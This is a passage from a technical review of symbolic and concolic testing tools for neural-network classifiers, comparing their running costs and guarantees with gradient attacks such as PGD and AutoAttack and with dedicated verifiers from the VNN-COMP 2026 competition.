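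A floating-point solver may return an input that doesn't quite satisfy the constraints, an error the tool can catch by running the network on that input. The solver may also wrongly report that no solution exists, which leaves no input to run. Gopinath and colleagues warn that linear solvers may behave unexpectedly when there is no solution, and that overflow can make their results unsound. Wrongly reporting that there is no solution causes a test generator to miss a test, and it can make a proof of robustness or fairness wrong if the proof relies on that result.

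Exact solvers avoid these errors, but they analyze a version of the network that uses exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results. Huang and colleagues therefore say that PyFair's proofs apply only to the classifier as encoded, which may differ in detail from the floating-point program.

The test (0.7, 0.3), which the linear program generated for the example network, shows how the two can differ. At this point, u2 = x1 + x2 − 1 is exactly 0. Double-precision arithmetic also gives 0 for 0.7 + 0.3 − 1, and DeepConcolic counts a value of 0 as active. But a program that adds the bias first computes −1 + 0.7 + 0.3 and gets about −6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which makes the unit inactive and changes the activation pattern.

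A small margin, such as requiring u2 to be at least 0.001, would avoid this problem but exclude any solution closer to the boundary.

### Repeating the search for every requirement

In the DeepConcolic paper, Sun and colleagues count sign-sign pairs only between neighbouring hidden layers. The small network therefore has 10 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 200 pairs, and the large one has 1,000 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1,000 = 2,000,000. (The formula in the structural coverage paper also counts pairs that involve the input and output layers. This gives one pair per weight, or 2,794,000 for the large network.)

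Suppose every linear program took one second, which is optimistic for the large network. Trying each requirement once would then take:

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Sign-sign coverage | 3.3 minutes | 23 days |

The real total could be lower because one new test can activate several units, and one pair of tests can cover many sign-sign requirements if several units in the next layer change state together. It could also be higher, since a requirement may need several attempts from different tests.

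Sun and colleagues also tried a shorter list of requirements. For each unit, they kept only the pairs with the ten largest incoming weights, because these probably have the most influence. Across their ten MNIST networks, coverage and the share of adversarial examples were comparable to those for the full list. In the large network, this would cut the number of pairs from 2,000,000 to 20,000 and the time from 23 days to under six hours. It would not shorten the list for the small network, where each unit has only ten inputs from the previous hidden layer.

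Another option is to sample the requirements. For VGG16, Sun and colleagues randomly chose 2,000 pairs and used groups of units instead of single units. Sampling limits the computation, but the resulting coverage figure is only an estimate for the full list.

### Ruling out every pattern

A search for a fault can stop at the first one it finds, but a proof that none exists must cover every pattern that an allowed input can produce. At one second per pattern, checking all 2^30 conceivable patterns of the small network would take 34 years. For the large network, the number of conceivable patterns has 904 digits.

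Many activation patterns cannot occur, and a tool can often discard large groups of them at once. For example, Böing and colleagues dropped infeasible paths after each layer.

PyFair's proof experiments show how much the number of patterns can vary. Huang and colleagues report how many solver queries PyFair completed for each of the five credit networks that ignored age:

| Hidden units in the original network | Queries | Time | Average time per query | Proof completed |
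|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2,062 | 1,798 s | 0.9 s | yes |
| 10 | 410 | 40 s | 0.1 s | yes |
| 50 | 231 | 1,800 s | 7.8 s | no |
| 100 | 212 | 1,800 s | 8.5 s | no |
| 124 | 3 | 1,800 s | 600 s | no |

The two copies in each paired network always have the same pattern, so the network with nine hidden units has at most 2^9 = 512 patterns and the one with ten has at most 1,024. But the network with ten units needed a fifth as many queries, because the number of units only limits how many patterns are possible, while the weights determine how many occur.

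The average time per query, which includes the time PyFair spent running the network and building formulas, also rose sharply in the larger networks. PyFair potentially had far more patterns to check in these networks, and it checked each one more slowly.

### Why one symbolic pixel is manageable

When PyCT makes one colour value of one pixel symbolic, all the other features keep their values, so it searches along a line through the input space. That line passes through far fewer patterns than the whole space contains.

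In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied the number of linear regions, the pieces of the input space on which a network computes a single linear function. For ReLU networks with random weights, they proved that the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of units, which is far below the exponential upper limit.

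As the input moves along a line, each unit's sum traces a zigzag. With typical weights, the zigzag crosses zero only a few times, so each unit adds only a few boundaries. One known exception uses 3n + 4 units to compute a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, which has exponentially many regions on a line. But its weights are finely balanced, and Hanin and Rolnick show that a little random noise removes most of the teeth.

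The proof covers random weights, while the testing tools work on trained networks. Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training, in fully connected MNIST networks with three hidden layers, along lines through the all-zero input and a random training image. The number of regions started very close to the number of units and stayed within a small factor of it over 20 rounds of training. If this holds for the large network, such a line would cross about 3,000 regions. Varying a single pixel would probably cross fewer, because it covers only a short stretch of a line.

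The difference is even larger for the networks PyCT searched. A standard VGG16 for CIFAR-10 images has about 276,000 ReLU units in its convolutional layers, which allow up to 2^276,000 conceivable activation patterns. The number of patterns along a line would be closer to 276,000 than to 2^276,000.

Convolution also reduces the computation spent on formulas. In the first layer of VGG16, each unit takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of the image, so one pixel affects only 576 of the layer's 65,536 units, and the rest keep ordinary numbers. The affected area grows in later layers, but much of the early computation needs no formulas.

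A third reason is that Hong and colleagues limited how far PyCT could follow its formulas. They set a maximum path length of 2,000 in their study of the search order, and a separate limit for each family of networks in their main comparison. These limits may have ended many searches early. On the two-layer Transformer, PyCT failed on 46 of 100 images. If each failure had lasted the full 900 seconds, the average time over all images would have been at least 414 seconds, but the reported average is 272. The results therefore show that PyCT can find faults on fairly short paths in large networks, but they do not show that it can search such networks thoroughly.

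Hanin and Rolnick's measurements are less encouraging for a tool like DeepCheck, which stays on the seed's pattern. They found that the average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary was between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For the large network, this would be at most 0.0005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 0.0039, nearly eight times as far. One-pixel attacks on the same pattern can still exist, because the nearest boundary may lie in a different direction from the pixel that DeepCheck changes. But as networks grow, a query about one pattern covers less of the seed's surroundings.

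### Computing the whole line without a solver

If a line crosses only a few thousand regions, a tool can list them all. Hanin and Rolnick got their counts this way, adding one layer at a time and working out where its units split the existing pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) also worked on computing a network exactly along a line.

The example network shows how this works. Keep x1 at 0.9, let x2 run from 0 to 1, and include the second-layer unit from earlier, z = ReLU(u2) − ReLU(u1) − 0.1:

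1. In the first layer, u1 = 0.9 − x2 changes sign at 0.9, and u2 = x2 − 0.1 changes sign at 0.1. This splits the line into three pieces.
2. On each piece, the sum inside z is linear. It is x2 − 1 below 0.1, 2·x2 − 1.1 between 0.1 and 0.9, and x2 − 0.2 above 0.9. Only the middle formula reaches zero on its own piece, at 0.55, so that piece splits in two.
3. The line now has four pieces, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.55 and 0.9. Both class scores are linear on each piece, and comparing them shows that the label changes from A to B at 0.35 and stays B up to 1.

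This gives every value of x2 that changes the label, including those above 0.9 that DeepCheck misses. If no value had changed the label, the calculation would have proved that too, apart from possible rounding errors.

The method also takes little computation. For each piece, it computes a value and a slope for every unit, which takes about as much work as two ordinary runs. For the large network with 3,000 pieces, this comes to about 17 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds.

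Solver search is therefore unnecessary for a ReLU network with one symbolic feature. For ordinary images, trying all 256 levels of the colour value is even simpler, and it also works for Transformers, whose attention layers aren't piecewise linear. PyCT treats the colour value as a continuous number between 0 and 1, so it can return a value that an ordinary image file cannot store.

These alternatives soon require too much computation as more features become symbolic. Two colour values have 65,536 combinations and four have about 4.3 billion. Hanin and Rolnick suggest, as a heuristic they had not yet proved, that the number of regions grows like the number of units raised to the power of the number of varying inputs. For the large network, this gives about 9 million regions for two symbolic pixels and 8 × 10^13 for four. A solver can then be worthwhile, because it can look for a fault without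 listing every combination. PyCT's earlier MNIST experiments, which made up to 32 pixels symbolic, illustrate the need for a solver better than its one-value attacks do.

### Comparing the times of the five tools

The table below gives typical tasks and times for each tool. PyFair's row covers only the 15 paired networks in which it found discrimination in the main experiment.

| Tool | Network | Symbolic inputs | Task | Time |
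|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic | 182 to 378 hidden units | all 784 pixels | solve one linear program | 0.49 to 0.94 s |
| DeepCheck | 30 hidden units | 1 or 2 pixels | change the label on the seed's pattern | not reported |
| NeuroSPF | 10-layer convolutional network | 1 pixel | change the label of one image | 54 s |
| PyCT | 108,262 to 14,995,146 parameters | 1 colour value | change the label | 272 to 500 s per image on average |
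| PyFair | 18 to 400 hidden units, counting both copies | all features | find one discriminatory pair | 10 s to 11.4 hours |

A curve fitted to these times against network size would be misleading. DeepConcolic's time is for a single call to the solver, while the PyCT and PyFair times cover whole searches. The time for a search that stops at its first fault also depends on how common faults are and how soon the tool happens to reach one. The hardware differed too, from a laptop with 8 GB of memory for DeepConcolic to desktop machines with 64 GB for PyCT.

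The papers also measure network size differently. Readers can count the hidden units from the DeepConcolic and PyFair papers, while Hong and colleagues report the number of parameters. A convolutional layer uses the same few weights at every position in an image, so it can have many units but few parameters. Usman and colleagues give neither figure for the MNIST network that NeuroSPF attacked in 54 seconds.

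Even for a single tool, running time doesn't rise consistently with network size. PyCT averaged 439 seconds on VGG16, which has 15 million parameters, and 470 seconds on a Transformer with fewer than 400,000. PyFair took 143 seconds on one census network and 1,380 seconds on another, although both had 24 hidden units before pairing and needed about the same number of queries (55 and 52).

### What a controlled experiment would vary

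A proper scaling experiment would use one tool, one data set, one machine and one solver, and change one thing at a time. One series of networks could have three hidden layers and widths of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. Another could keep the width at 100 and vary the number of layers. A third could use a single network and make 1, 2, 4, 8 and more inputs symbolic. All the networks should have similar accuracy. Each design would need several networks trained from different random starting weights, because running times can differ greatly between networks of the same size, as they did for PyFair's two census networks.

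The task also has to stay the same. It would be best to use a question that the tool must answer completely, such as whether any value of a given pixel changes the label, because the time would then not depend on how soon the tool happened to find a fault. The experimenters should record the number of queries and, separately, the time spent running the network, building formulas and solving them. They should also report how many searches ran out of time.

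Such an experiment should start with a single linear program on wider networks. Existing measurements stop at layers of 98 units. The structural coverage paper already describes the program, so testing whether the solving time stays near one second with layers of 1,000 units would take little new work.

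## How the tools compare with gradient attacks and dedicated verifiers

Anyone testing a trained network can also use gradient attacks or dedicated verifiers. Gradient attacks usually need less computation than symbolic execution, but a failed attack does not prove that the network has no faults. Verifiers try either to find a fault or to prove that a whole region of inputs contains none. In practice, the comparison depends on what the symbolic tools find that these methods miss.

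### Projected gradient descent

The most popular attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), according to Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It repeats the step of the fast gradient sign method and keeps the result within a distance limit. For L∞ distance, each iteration is:

x ← clip(x + step · sign(gradient of the loss at x))

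The loss rises as the network does worse on the correct label. Clipping pulls a feature back if it has moved too far from the seed or out of its allowed range. Each iteration takes one forward pass to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

In the example network, PGD starts from the seed (0.9, 0.3) with a limit of 0.05 and a step of 0.02. Raising either feature favours B, so PGD raises both. It reaches (0.92, 0.32), where A still wins 0.60 to 0.53, and then (0.94, 0.34), where B wins 0.61 to 0.60.

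With a limit of 0.03, PGD gets stuck at (0.93, 0.33), which the network still labels A. Symbolic analysis can go further and prove that no adversarial example exists within that limit. Both hidden units are active on every input within 0.03 of the seed, so a single linear program covers the whole region, and that program is infeasible.

PGD can also miss faults. The seed (0.4, 0.45) gets label B, with scores of 0 and 0.05, while the nearby point (0.46, 0.40) gets label A. Both hidden units are inactive at the seed, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. A concolic tool could leave this zero-gradient region by negating the condition on u1. PGD can also leave it by starting from random points near the seed, which takes little extra computation. With a limit of 0.1, about 28% of random starts activate u1, and from those the gradient leads to label A.

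### AutoAttack and its cost

Croce and Hein attribute many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the softmax probabilities. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant doesn't change the labels it predicts, but it can push the winning probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, which makes the network look robust when it isn't.

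"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" introduces a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It also proposes a loss that stays the same when the model's output scores are rescaled, because it divides the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. On models trained to resist L∞ changes, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%, while the new version with the proposed loss lowered it to 48.53%.

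AutoAttack combines two forms of this improved PGD with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower.

AutoAttack is still a standard test. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares fast ways of training robust networks, uses it alongside PGD with 10, 20 and 50 iterations. Fifty PGD iterations take about 100 passes through the network, while AutoAttack takes up to 7,566 passes per input, according to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Frontiers*. For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, 7,566 passes require roughly 21 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds.

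### The missing comparison

The main experiments on DeepConcolic, DeepCheck, NeuroSPF, PyCT and PyFair do not compare them with PGD or AutoAttack under a shared distance limit. Their baselines, which are weaker or serve other purposes, are DeepXplore, random sampling, the fast gradient sign method on one image, and differential evolution, which uses only the network's outputs. These experiments therefore can't show that symbolic search finds faults a strong gradient attack would miss.

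In their 2018 survey, Huang and colleagues argue for symbolic methods on the grounds that random mutation and fuzzing cannot guarantee that a given test objective will be met. This is a fair criticism of random testing, but gradient attacks are also directed at a definite objective. Sun and colleagues themselves switch to a gradient search for large networks.

### How verifiers cover many patterns at once

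A dedicated verifier starts from a region of inputs instead of a single path. It computes bounds on every unit's value over that region, and splits the problem into cases only if the bounds are too loose to show whether the property being checked holds.

Suppose a verifier has to show that the example network gives label A to every input within a given L∞ distance of (0.6, 0.2):

1. For a distance of 0.12, x1 lies between 0.48 and 0.72 and x2 between 0.08 and 0.32. Score A is therefore at least 0.16. The sum u2 is at most 0.04, so score B is at most 0.13. A always wins, although u2 is active in part of the region and inactive in the rest.
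2. For a distance of 0.15, the same calculation gives only that A is at least 0.1 and B is at most 0.25. This doesn't settle the question, so the verifier splits on u2.
3. If u2 is inactive, B is 0.05 and A is still at least 0.1.
4. If u2 is active, A minus B equals 1.95 − x1 − 3·x2, which is at least 0.15. A wins in both cases, so the proof is complete.

The first proof covers two patterns without examining either separately. In a larger network, one such calculation can cover an enormous number of patterns. Leading verifiers get tighter limits by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of intervals. They also process many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

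### Why no known method is always fast

Each split can double the number of cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT problem lists clauses such as "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, describe a version of the construction:

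- Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. The condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 forces it to be exactly 0 or 1.
- The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the unit ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- The network's output is 1 minus the sum of the clause units, so it is 1 only if every clause is true.

Finding an input that meets the conditions and gives an output of 1 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method can do. The same limit applies to a concolic tool that tries to cover every path. This limit concerns the worst case, and many networks are far easier.

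### The 2026 verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition measures how well network verifiers perform in practice. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

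The table compares it with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then computes bounds without splitting:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Faults found by α,β-CROWN | Faults found by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 662 | 662 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 180 | 152 | 127 | 126 |
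| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 33 | 33 |
| Vision Transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks built from 3-SAT problems | 100 to 35,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 34 |
| SoundnessBench | 1.7 million | 60 | 59 | 45 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 properties, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. It also settled all 100 problems built from 3-SAT, so NP-completeness does not make every such problem hard in practice.

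Over the whole track, SuperSimple found 1,007 faults, or 85% as many as the winner. A tester who only wants to find faults can therefore find most of them with a basic gradient attack. The exception is SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples designed to evade attacks such as PGD. Its problems are synthetic, so they show that hidden faults can exist but not how common they are in ordinary networks.

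The 94% comes from benchmarks that entrants vote into the main track and can tune their tools to, so it is not a success rate for arbitrary networks. Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 Transformer problems, but a false proof would be hard to expose because the benchmark's designers had removed images on which PGD found an adversarial example.

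None of the five symbolic and concolic tools entered the competition. The most similar entrant is probably nnenum, which passes sets of inputs through the layers, solves linear programs and developed from a method called geometric path enumeration. It solved 1,378 problems, fewer than half as many as the winner, but it competed on only about half of the benchmarks.

### General program verifiers on network code

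Most dedicated verifiers ignore rounding, even though rounding can create faults that exist only in the deployed code. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. Verifiers for ordinary programs can account for this rounding.

In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on C code for 32 networks with 607 safety properties. Leading program verifiers often failed to give correct answers. For the 2025 study, Manino and colleagues expanded the benchmark to 912 problems with expected answers and ran eight program verifiers, with 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, a verifier answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly.

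CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The average share of correct answers was 42% for single layers but below 10% for every category of whole networks. On 296 problems from VNN-COMP's reinforcement learning networks, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none.

Both benchmarks contain networks built from logic problems, which allows a rough comparison. In VNN-COMP, where these are all 3-SAT problems, four tools solved all 100. In the C benchmark, which does not limit clauses to three terms, ESBMC solved 16 of 96, while CBMC solved 41 and got 24 wrong. The gap is very wide, although the problems are not identical and the program verifiers have the harder job of modelling every rounding step.

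These results also raise doubts about NeuroSPF and PyCT, although the study tested neither, because ESBMC, like them, runs programs symbolically and passes the resulting formulas to an SMT solver. The main attraction of a general engine is that its users do not have to build a verifier, but building one has become easier. Vibecheck, which settled 3,108 problems and came second in VNN-COMP 2026, took two months to build with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

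### Adding logical constraints to a gradient search

Symbolic tools can accept almost any condition their solver supports, while a standard gradient attack only limits how far the input can move from the original. *CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) narrows this difference by turning logical conditions into a loss that is zero when the conditions hold. For example, x1 ≤ 0.9 can become max(0, x1 − 0.9). "And" adds two losses, and "or" multiplies them, so the product is zero when either condition holds. CGDTest adds the gradients of this loss and the usual classification loss, and uses the sum to update the input until it has the desired label and meets the conditions.

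Nagisetty and colleagues compared it with other tools on image classifiers, using three kinds of condition:

- an L∞ distance of at most 0.2
- the original label must come second, with no distance limit
- the change must be a slight spatial distortion of the image

Each score below is a tool's total time in seconds, with a penalty of 1,200 seconds for each problem it failed to settle within ten minutes. Lower is better, and a score of 780,000 means the tool settled none of the problems.

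| Tool | L∞ limit | Original label second | Spatial distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17,459 | not supported | not supported |
| CGDTest | 18,476 | 143,011 | 45,171 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 43,221 | not supported | not supported |
| Crown-IBP (verifier) | 585,099 | 606,400 | not supported |
| Marabou (verifier) | 703,057 | 728,377 | not supported |
| Genetic algorithm | 703,212 | 735,509 | 761,187 |

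According to the paper's abstract, CGDTest beats existing testing tools under the L∞ limit, but AutoAttack did slightly better in this table. The limit also favours attacks over verifiers, because 0.2 is a fifth of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Judging by its score, AutoAttack failed on at most 14 of the 650 problems, so nearly every image had an adversarial example within the limit.

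CGDTest's large leads are on the other two conditions, where it had no strong gradient-based competitor. These results show that gradient search can handle much richer conditions than a distance limit. But gradient search can get stuck before finding a solution, and it can never prove that none exists. CGDTest came fifth of 11 at VNN-COMP 2022, even though it could not prove any property.

### Where a symbolic tool might still be worth using

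Sparse changes look promising for symbolic tools because, as Scionis and colleagues point out, existing robustness benchmarks do not cover them. Scionis and colleagues build sets of gradient attacks for L0 distance as well as for the usual measures. PyCT's one-value attacks are weak evidence that a solver helps, because such attacks can be found without one. A better test would compare PyCT with a strong L0 attack on the same images, allowing both to change several pixels under the same pixel and time limits.

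Support for rich input conditions is a weaker reason to use symbolic execution than it once was, because CGDTest and current verifiers also accept many of them. VNN-LIB 2.0, the format introduced for the 2026 competition, can express linear conditions and properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. PyFair, by contrast, has to build a special paired network to compare two runs. One new benchmark in this format tests whether aircraft collision-avoidance networks respond monotonically, which requires comparing their outputs on two inputs. Four verifiers found a violation in all 50 of its problems.

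A solver still has an advantage when features must take whole-number values or satisfy exact equations, because a gradient search may have to round its answer, which can violate a condition. In its text experiments, for instance, CGDTest discards results that differ from the original in words it was not allowed to change. PyFair's experiments involve whole-number features such as age, but simple random sampling often found discrimination much faster than PyFair did.

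In principle, the case for symbolic and concolic tools is strongest when a network is surrounded by ordinary code. Suppose a program rounds an applicant's details, refuses anyone below a fixed income, and sends the rest to a network. The rounding and the fixed rule provide little useful gradient for an attack, and a verifier normally takes a network file as input, not a whole program. NeuroSPF or PyCT could treat the rules as ordinary branches. But the main experiments on both tools test networks alone, and the NeuroCodeBench results suggest that the network would remain the bottleneck. Using a general engine for the surrounding code and a dedicated verifier for the network might be a sensible compromise, but this would need testing.

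The last advantage of these tools is that they can give an exact answer for one pattern. A gradient attack can only show that the smallest harmful change is no larger than the one it found. A linear program can find the smallest harmful change within a pattern or prove that the pattern contains none. But this guarantee applies only to a small region. Around the seed (0.6, 0.2), the pattern stays the same only up to an L∞ distance of 0.1, while the verifier used two cases to prove the label safe up to 0.15. The gap is likely to be much wider in large networks, because the nearest pattern boundary can be less than a single grey level away.
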